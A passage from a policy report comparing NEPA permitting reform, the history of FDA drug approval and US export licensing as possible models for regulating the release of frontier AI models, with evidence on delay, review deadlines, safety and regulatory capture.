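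Evidence on the costs is stronger, though it falls short of proof. The economist Leah Brooks and the legal scholar Zachary Liscow found in *Infrastructure Costs* (2023) that real spending per mile on interstate highways more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Wages and the price of materials did not explain the rise. Growth in incomes and house prices accounted for about half of it. The rise also coincided with the growth of what they call "citizen voice", residents' new powers to influence or challenge government projects. NEPA was only one of those powers, so the study cannot isolate its effect. Some of the extra money may also have bought things residents valued, such as noise barriers or a route around a neighbourhood.

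In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, more broadly questions two assumptions lawyers often make: that more procedure makes agencies more legitimate, and that it protects them from capture. He argues that each extra step takes up staff time and gives organised interests another chance to obstruct, which companies with lawyers can use better than the general public can. On this view, an agency that cannot act fails the public, as does one that acts badly.

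Bagley's argument is stronger the more one trusts the agency. *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026) argues that without meaningful remedies in court, NEPA becomes almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith. Sankar works for Earthjustice, which represents environmental groups and communities for free. Its political arm, Earthjustice Action (2026), says that limits on lawsuits "silence affected communities" without making government more efficient.

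Both sides could be right about different projects. A tribe whose burial ground lies in the path of a pipeline may be able to influence the agency only by suing. Owners of expensive houses who dislike the view of a wind farm can use the same procedure, and their delay may prolong pollution that the wind farm would have reduced.

### The reforms of 2023 to 2026

Congress first tried setting deadlines in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which gave agencies one year for an assessment and two years for a full statement. The Act also limited most statements to 150 pages and unusually complex ones to 300, not counting appendices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies could extend the two years in writing for as long as the statement needed. A project was not deemed approved if the agency missed a deadline. The figures the Council published in January 2025 could not show whether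 the two-year deadline worked, because it had been in force for less than two years.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what an environmental review covers and how well it covers it (Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*). The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a railway for carrying crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the impact statement partly for neglecting the effects of drilling for the oil and refining it. The justices held that the agency did not have to consider those effects.

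Lower courts have followed that instruction. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's survey of dozens of rulings, finds that judges now defer to agencies on nearly every part of a review. Agencies can still lose if they miss a specific legal requirement or fail to explain their reasoning.

Also in 2025, the Council withdrew the regulations that had set NEPA procedures for all federal agencies. Each agency now uses its own procedures, which it can adapt to its work, but a developer who needs permits from several agencies must follow several sets of rules.

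The House passed the SPEED Act, a bill to narrow NEPA reviews and the lawsuits over them, in December 2025. A Senate bill with wider scope overtook it. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026. According to Joule Post, its main changes to NEPA lawsuits are these:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue, where they previously had up to six years.
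- Only people who raised an issue during the public comment period, and who allege direct harm, can sue over it.
- A court that finds a study inadequate can only return it to the agency, and the project may proceed in the meantime.
- A court can no longer grant a preliminary injunction, an order to stop work before the final ruling, on the basis of a possible NEPA violation alone.

Joule Post calls the 150-day limit the sharpest change. Bookbinder opposed the bill, but he thinks the limit matters less than it seems, because people who have followed a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue and usually want to file quickly. He objects far more to the loss of remedies, because an agency that knows a project is safe from cancellation has little reason to study it properly. His view seems more persuasive, since most of an opponent's bargaining power came from the threat to stop construction,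 and a suit that leaves the permit in force is a much smaller threat to the developer.

Bookbinder also concedes that long reviews under the old system gave environmental groups time to organise and educate the public, and he expects shorter timelines to take some of that time away. Some opponents therefore valued the delay itself, whatever the study might find.

The new law only partly solves the problem of slow agencies. As introduced, the bill let applicants enforce deadlines in court and penalised officials who missed them. The head of a late agency could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency had finished. But penalties cannot replace missing staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must authorise and then provide enough money to rebuild the agencies' capacity if it wants them to issue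 permits well.

### Who gains influence

Under the old rules, anyone harmed by an agency's decision could sue over any issue raised in comments, even if someone else had raised it. They did not have to persuade other residents, and could keep suing after most of them had accepted the project. This favoured people who could pay for years of legal work or had a group like Earthjustice to do it for them.

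Cape Wind, a plan for 130 turbines off the coast of Massachusetts, shows how well-funded residents can delay a project. William Koch, a billionaire energy executive with a house in the area, chaired the main group opposing it. Opponents sued repeatedly over more than a decade and lost most of their cases. The developer missed a deadline in its contracts with two electricity companies. The companies cancelled the contracts in 2015, and the developer abandoned the project in 2017.

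Competitors have fewer grounds to sue. Courts generally reject NEPA suits that rest on commercial losses alone, because Congress wrote the law to protect the environment. A rival can still sue if it has an environmental injury of its own, or fund a group that has one, and the complaint need not mention the rival's real motive.

BAAJA shifts influence towards developers and the agencies that approve their projects. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that renewable energy companies, manufacturers, the oil and gas industry and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, all backed the bill. Many environmental advocates and several tribal groups opposed it. Among objectors, the comment rule favours organisations that follow every project and can submit long lists of issues. A neighbour who notices a danger late, or who left someone else to raise it, can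 no longer sue over it.

Government officials also obstructed projects, and the act makes it harder for them to revoke a permit. Geman describes this as a priority for renewables groups and for Democrats angry about the Trump administration's barriers to renewables projects. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a supportive guide to the bill, lists "political abuse" as a threat to all infrastructure. Limiting lawsuits would not have addressed that threat, because it comes from the officials who issue the permits. But Bookbinder objects that the bill as introduced would have fixed a permit's terms permanently, so an agency could not tighten them even if circumstances changed.

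### What carries over to the release of an AI model

NEPA applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make. An American developer can release a model without a federal permit, so a court usually has no approval to cancel. The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 to halt frontier AI development relied on California's unfair-competition laws rather than NEPA.

A similar power could still arise by accident if Congress required a safety study before release and judges could suspend the release over a bad study. Anyone with the right to sue would then have a veto point, even though the statute required only a report. If judges could only ask for a better report while the model stayed on sale, the developer would have less reason to do the study well.

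BAAJA's approach of letting a project proceed while the agency corrects the study would suit some AI models better than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if the corrected study reveals a danger, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. A permit that officials could not later tighten would also suit AI poorly, because users often discover what a model can do only after its release.

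Delay would hurt an AI developer more than a builder. A solar farm that opens a year late can still sell electricity for decades. If a developer expects to lead its rivals for six months, an eight-week suspension would use up almost a third of that lead, and the 150 days that BAAJA allows just for filing a suit would use up most of it. An objector could therefore win a concession by threatening a much shorter delay. A delay of a few weeks can also do more good than it usually would in a dispute over a mine, for example if software companies use the time to fix vulnerabilities that the model has found. A pause of fixed length for a stated purpose would keep that benefit without letting objectors threaten an open-ended delay.

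Harm from a frontier model is also less tied to one place. A proposed mine has a fixed site, so people who live beside it can show how it would affect them. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could harm people in any country, most of whom could neither comment on an American review nor sue over it. A strict test of direct harm might exclude nearly all of them, while a loose one would admit almost anybody. A public agency can act for people who cannot yet know that they will be harmed.

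Public comment would also work less well for frontier AI. NEPA depends on a published study that outsiders can check against their own knowledge of a river or a road. A regulator could not safely publish the details of a test for weapons capabilities, so most objectors would have little evidence to base their objections on.

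## Drug approval: from a power to object to a duty to approve

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated new medicines under both main designs. From 1938 to 1962, a company could start selling a drug when a waiting period ended, unless the agency objected. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for the agency to approve the drug. This is a better comparison than most because the same agency oversaw the same industry before and after the change, although Congress also raised the standard of proof when it changed the default.

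### Thalidomide under the 1938 rule

In the autumn of 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required a test. Congress was already considering a new drug law. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers describes a campaign of attrition that lasted five years and one day from the first bill to the final legislative step.

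The U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required companies to file evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. Unless officials intervened, the application took effect on the 60th day after filing, and the company could then sell the drug. Officials could postpone that date to no later than 180 days after filing, and could refuse an application only after offering the company a hearing.

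In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that Germans could already buy without a prescription. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She thought the claims too good to be true. She and two colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, found the application "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

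On 10 November, as the 60 days ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that its animal and human studies were unfinished. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that this restarted the 60-day clock without approving or rejecting the drug. She did the same several more times. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that companies then regarded "open-door access" to FDA officials as their right. Merrell's representatives used this access, telephoning Kelsey repeatedly and complaining to her superiors, and they called her objections "slightly libelous", according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*.

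Thalidomide came off the German market in November 1961 after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its American application four months later. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with damage from the drug.

Supporters of deemed approval can point out that the system worked when Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market. She could block the drug by finding the evidence inadequate, without having to prove that it was dangerous. If she had needed to show harm, the agency would have let the drug through, because nobody there knew about the birth defects in November 1960.

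But Kelsey succeeded by restarting the 60-day clock, and an agency that can do so whenever it likes has something close to a permission regime. Without that power, the agency depends on an official who has doubts finishing her letter by the 60th day. The delay also helped only because patients abroad were taking the drug in the meantime, and their children's injuries provided the evidence that the application lacked.

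Another weakness of the 1938 rule was that it barely regulated trials. While Merrell waited, it gave about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients. The drug caused birth defects in at least 17 children in the United States, most of them exposed through these supposed trials.

### What Congress changed in 1962

The scandal revived a stalled drug bill from Senator Estes Kefauver, whose hearings had mostly concerned prices and useless medicines. In the 1962 amendments, the U.S. Congress added "and effectiveness" after "safety" in the definition of a new drug, so a company now had to prove that its product worked. The amendments also tightened control over trials, required patients' informed consent and made the FDA reassess every drug introduced since 1938, according to *Part III* of the agency's own history.

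The default also changed. Under current U.S. law, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines unless an approval is in effect. The agency has 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, but if it misses that deadline, the drug stays off the market. The agency must approve a drug that meets the standard, so a company with good evidence has a right to approval, but in practice it has no quick way to enforce that right.

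Thalidomide was a poor argument for requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective, which was the part of the law that affected them most. The drug worked as a sedative, and the old safety standard had been enough to stop it. Most of the later debate about cost concerns the effectiveness requirement.

### How a drug reaches patients now

After testing a drug in the laboratory and on animals, a company applies to test it in people. The older default still applies at this stage, so the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a *clinical hold*. This is reasonable because if the FDA objects too late, a few dozen supervised volunteers are exposed to the drug, whereas a mistaken approval exposes everyone whose doctor prescribes it.

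Trials then usually run in three phases:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
- Phase 2 gives it to as many as several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
- Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients.

The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the agency then review the results. They aim to finish within six months for *priority* drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and within ten months for most others. For most novel drugs, that period now starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete.

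The agency may ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the application in public and vote, but it does not have to follow the vote. It then either approves the drug or sends a *complete response letter*, which lists the problems with the application. The company can correct them and apply again.

Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. If 3,000 people take a drug that seriously harms one patient in 10,000, the trial has a 74 per cent chance of producing no cases. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports after sales begin. It can order further studies, add warnings to the label (the most serious is a *boxed warning*) or have the drug withdrawn.

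The agency relies more heavily on this later stage when it grants *accelerated approval*, a route it opened in 1992 for serious diseases. A company can then sell a drug based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, while it gathers proof that patients benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, typically by adding a warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

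### The fall in new drugs after 1962

The best-known estimate of the amendments' cost comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman fitted a model to the earlier years that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market. It projected far more drugs after 1962 than companies introduced. He put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their spending on medicines.

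He also looked for an offsetting benefit. If the old rule had let through many useless drugs, doctors would have tried and abandoned them, and sales of pre-1962 drugs would have fallen faster than sales of later ones. He found little difference and concluded that the market had already been weeding out useless drugs.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, three years before the law changed. The FDA argued that the drugs that disappeared were mostly minor variations and that important advances came as often as before. The agency also reassessed older medicines, and by 1984 it had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for decades. This finding and Peltzman's can both be right, because he counted new chemical compounds and many of the ineffective products were combinations of old ingredients.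 But the FDA's finding casts doubt on his assumption that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, since many patients recover without treatment.

A comparison with Britain helps separate the law's effect from other causes. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) measured how many new drugs companies produced for each dollar of research. Over the 1960s that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly. They inferred that the amendments had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. This comparison is more convincing than the raw fall from 40 to 16, because whatever made research harder everywhere should also have affected Britain.

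The number of patients the missing drugs would have helped is much harder to estimate. The pharmacologist William Wardell popularised the phrase *drug lag* for Americans' wait for drugs already sold abroad, and estimated that one such drug, the heart medicine practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that practolol could damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. This made the FDA's slowness to approve practolol, which had looked like a harmful false refusal in 1973, look like good judgement.

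### Deadlines and later safety problems

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about slow approvals than about refusals. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies help pay for the review of their products and the agency promises to decide 90 per cent of applications by a target date. If the agency misses the target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees, but the drug does not automatically go on the market, as it would have before 1962.

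The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so much of the earlier delay probably came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the danger of the drugs.

The deadlines also changed when officials made their decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied approvals of new drugs going back to 1950. After Congress introduced the deadlines, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines, the rate in the sixth month had been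 unusually low.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. In their original figures, 14 per cent of these drugs later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce the result. An FDA official also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

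Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings and said the FDA's records omitted many more. His corrected figures, in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. The gap remained, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of disputed warnings could affect it.

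The 2012 paper analyzed 337 drugs and accounted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is less reliable.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so they could cluster near the deadline and cause more problems even if no one hurried. Carpenter and his co-authors tested this by comparing the deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after similarly long reviews before 1992, and still found more problems among the deadline drugs. They suspect that officials who are short of time skimp on the last stage of the work, when they write the label warnings and plan how to manage known risks.

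In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, with a median follow-up of nearly 12 years. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety announcement. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline and 2.2 times as frequent among those with accelerated approval. However, they were less than half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days as among the others. Speed alone is therefore not the problem, since a quick review often means an easy case. A decision that officials rush at the end of a long review is more worrying.

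Few of these events show that the original approval was a mistake. Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, and a drug with a boxed warning can still do far more good than harm. *How safe are new drugs?* cites an older count in which 16 of 548 new drugs, or 2.9 per cent, were withdrawn in the United States for safety reasons.

The deadlines may have done more good than harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access under the 1992 law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, so the total harm could be higher. The FDA began to relax its targets in 2008. Allowing reviewers a short extension when they ask for one would keep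 most of the gain in speed and remove the reason to rush. Legislators could consider the same provision for AI bills that set deadlines.

### How much proof to require for each disease

A regulator can approve drugs quickly and still demand too much or too little evidence. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of looking effective in a trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked whether the same threshold makes sense for every disease.

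"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" uses data on the burden of each disease to calculate which approval threshold would do the least expected harm. The threshold is the accepted chance that a trial will make an ineffective drug look effective, conventionally 2.5 per cent. A looser threshold exposes more patients to the side effects of ineffective drugs, while a stricter one leaves more patients with a disease that an effective drug could have treated. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, stricter than current practice.

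An example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, half of which work, in trials with an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that works. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 25 per cent would let through about 113 more useless drugs, but it would also raise the chance of detecting an effective drug to 98 per cent, adding about 92 useful ones. The looser threshold is better if missing a useful drug is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as approving a useless one. That is plausible for a cancer that is nearly always fatal, but much less so for a mild condition with good treatments.

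Requiring two successful trials has the same effect as requiring two reviewers to agree. A useless drug passes both with probability 0.025², or one in 1,600, but an effective drug passes both only 64 per cent of the time.

The calculation leaves out how companies would respond. If a weak result were enough for approval, a company would have less reason to pay for a trial that could produce a strong one, and doctors would know less about the drugs they prescribed. Patients might also give up a modestly helpful treatment for a new one that does nothing. These objections justify a threshold stricter than 25 per cent for pancreatic cancer, but they don't justify using the same threshold for every disease.

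### Why officials fear one mistake more than the other

An FDA official who approves a dangerous drug can expect newspapers to print the victims' names and Congress to hold hearings. An official who delays a good drug rarely faces either. If a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, an unnecessary 14-month delay results in nearly 1,200 deaths. The families blame the disease, and in most cases nobody could say which patients the drug would have saved.

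Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug. The same imbalance affects individual decisions. Carpenter and colleagues observe that refusing a drug shortly before its review deadline often just returns the work to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation than a bad approval.

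The imbalance shrinks when the people who are waiting can organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon made it easier to get them. Deadlines also make delay visible. A missed date is obvious the next day, whereas the first safety event in Downing's sample typically came about four years after approval. A reviewer in the final week before a deadline therefore has a reason to approve that reviewers in the 1970s did not have.

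Publishing refusals would help outsiders judge whether they were justified. The FDA began releasing its complete response letters in 2025, which let doctors and investors compare its reasons with the companies' accounts. By November 2026 it appeared to have paused the practice, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

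### Fees, careers and aducanumab

Drug companies pay much of the cost of reviewing their own products. Fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, and by the early 2020s they paid for about two-thirds of its work on human medicines. A company owes its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it. But the fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry, which gives companies a say in how fast the agency works. The evidence on deadlines suggests that this pace can affect safety.

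Reviewers may also hope to work for the companies they regulate. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs from the previous decade. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 were working for or advising drug companies. This does not prove that they had been lenient, since few other employers need people who can assess a cancer trial, and companies may value a reviewer with a reputation for rigour. A better test would compare the decisions of reviewers who later joined the industry with those of reviewers who stayed at the agency.

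The strongest modern case for capture is aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. It then reported that, with more data, one of them showed a small benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency's statisticians were also unconvinced.

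The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three members of the advisory committee resigned. Congressional investigators later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the committee, and called the process "rife with irregularities". Medicare refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

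The FDA's statisticians and outside committee examined aducanumab but could only advise, so Biogen needed to persuade only the officials who would sign the approval. Laffont and Martimort's argument that divided authority resists capture does not apply here, because it assumes that each regulator controls part of the outcome.

Like Biogen, the Alzheimer's Association pressed for approval, campaigning on behalf of patients who had seen no new treatment since 2003. Carpenter's research suggests that such groups often matter more than companies. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), he studied 450 drugs and found that the FDA moved faster when the disease had wealthy patient organisations and more press coverage. On his account, the agency protects its reputation with patients, doctors and politicians, and companies benefit when those audiences also want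 a drug approved.

Large companies often get quicker approvals. His *Protection without Capture* (2004) argues that an honest regulator would produce the same pattern, because officials learn from a company's earlier applications how far to trust its data. Thomas, one of the economists behind the British comparison, later found that the 1962 rules had badly damaged research at small American drug companies, while the largest gained sales from the weaker competition.

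Reputation explains the general pattern of approvals better than capture does. It explains the approval of aducanumab less well, because an agency concerned about its standing among doctors had good reason to listen to a committee that found the evidence inadequate by ten votes to none. Both pressures probably contributed, and they are hard to tell apart when a patient group shares a company's goal.

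### Political pressure and the priority vouchers

Politicians can push the FDA to restrict a safe drug or to authorise an ineffective one. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency's finding that girls under 17 could safely buy a morning-after pill without a prescription, and it took a court order in 2013 to lift the limit. In March 2020 the agency authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. It withdrew the authorisation in June, after trials found no benefit.

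The national priority vouchers gave political appointees a more regular role. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, launched the programme in June 2025 to shorten reviews from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. A drug could qualify by serving any of five national priorities, among them affordability and moving production to the United States (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). A review council discussed each application with senior officials, but the FDA centre responsible for the drug kept the final decision and applied the usual standards.

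By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's new drugs office, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's conference report *DIA*. Peter Lurie, another former FDA official, said the programme handed review decisions to political appointees (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*).

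Critics also suspected the programme of favouring companies that had met the president's demands, for example by lowering prices. Nobody has shown that a company obtained a voucher this way, and cheaper medicine is a public benefit, but a drug's price has no bearing on whether it is safe. Because no company can sell a drug without approval, eight months of earlier sales can be worth a great deal, and an official who controls the queue can ask for concessions without threatening a refusal. Here the pressure came through a faster route for favoured products, which a legislator could easily mistake for a harmless way to reduce delay.

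The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary resigned in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denied this. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme, and McGovern notes that the two most recent approvals did not go through the council.

The agency has also lacked a permanent head since May. President Trump withdrew his nominee, Heidi Overton, in mid-November as support among Senate Republicans wavered, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner, a physician and vaccine sceptic, as the next acting commissioner. Her predecessor, Kyle Diamantas, had submitted his resignation, effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA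 commissioner*, 2026).

Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, sees little chance that the Senate will confirm a permanent commissioner before the president's term ends. Drug developers are asking for more predictable decisions, and the FDA's user fees are due for renewal. Because no drug can go on sale until the FDA approves it, an acting commissioner who distrusts a type of product can delay it without a change in the law.

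## Export licensing: several agencies with a route to a final decision

The FDA alone decides whether to approve a drug, but four departments may review an American company's proposed export of an advanced computer chip. If each had a veto, they would block many harmless exports, so the export rules give a department that disagrees a right of appeal instead.

Most exports need no licence. Whether one does depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls *dual-use* items, such as chips and radars with both civilian and military uses. It also keeps the *Entity List* of foreign organisations it considers a security risk. Exports to these organisations may need a licence even when others in the same country can buy the same goods without one. A licence requirement creates a permission regime,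 with BIS as the approving authority.

### How a disagreement reaches the president

Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), set up the licensing procedure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps it almost unchanged in its current regulations, *Part 750*. After registering an application, BIS has nine days to approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, though each can exempt types of application it does not want to see. The three departments look for partly different hazards, with Defense concentrating on military risks, Energy on nuclear ones and State on foreign policy.

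Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. It must support a recommendation to refuse with reasons and a legal basis, and if it misses the deadline, it counts as having no objection. When the reviewers disagree, the case moves up in stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Time to decide | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair alone, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 days | Any reviewing department, within 5 days |
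| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days | Any dissenting department, within 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | Heads of the departments, by majority vote | 11 days | Any dissenting department, within 5 days |
| President | The president | No limit | Nobody |

A department can appeal against a refusal as well as an approval. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, and the department's head must sign later ones. An objection therefore goes forward only if increasingly senior officials think it is worth their time. If one department loses and appeals every vote, and everyone uses all the time allowed, the case reaches the president on day 90, which is 51 days after the reviewers' recommendations were due. The department can delay the export until then, but at that point only the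 president can stop it.

At the first stage, Commerce's appointee can approve an export that the other three departments all oppose. At the next two stages, the other departments can outvote Commerce. The 1995 order also gave a vote to an arms control agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999. That leaves four voters, and the published rules include no way to break a tie.

If Defense does not answer, BIS can go ahead without it, but if BIS does not answer, the exporter must keep waiting. The regulations require BIS to resolve each application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent on tasks such as checking the buyer or waiting for the applicant's replies. An application that passes this limit is not automatically approved, though, and the 1995 order gives exporters no right to enforce the limit in court. An exporter still waiting has no decision to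 appeal, whereas one that BIS intends to refuse gets written reasons, 20 days to respond and a later right of appeal.

The departments do not always have the same information. The Government Accountability Office's audit, *Export Controls* (2025), reports that officials sometimes recommended refusal just to start the dispute procedure, because BIS then had to share more of what it knew. BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that few people in the other departments could open. Some disputes would therefore have been unnecessary if reviewers had seen the whole file at the start.

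Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said that the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Defense found out only when its staff looked up old licences as precedents. Because BIS issues the licence, it can undo a compromise reached in a dispute unless someone checks the final text.

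### The backlog of 2025 and 2026

BIS processed 24,782 applications in the 2013 fiscal year and 37,943 in 2023, according to GAO. The part of the bureau that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so the number of applications per position rose by about half. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS approved 85 per cent of the 2023 applications. It returned some of the others without a decision, so it refused fewer than 15 per cent.

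The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process a license application in fiscal 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, when it processed about 30,500 applications. Its *Annual Report to Congress* describes the 2025 pace as expeditious and says that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. In a July 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) called the rise from 38 to 62 days a stark increase. Most of that rise came in fiscal 2024, before the Trump administration took office.

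The official average review time covers only applications that BIS has finished, so one that has been waiting for 18 months does not affect it. Exporters report much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 companies in early 2026, 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the others. The survey reached companies through trade associations, and frustrated exporters were probably more likely to reply. A second survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), found applications pending for one to two years.

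A staff shortage explains part of the backlog, since the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its workforce, according to the Senate letter. But several companies told CSIS that BIS also held applications for China at the final stage while staff waited for guidance from its leaders, which the shortage does not explain. The other departments had normally finished their work by then. BIS is the only body that can block an export by not acting, and the appeals procedure has no remedy for that.

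Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones.

### Chips for China

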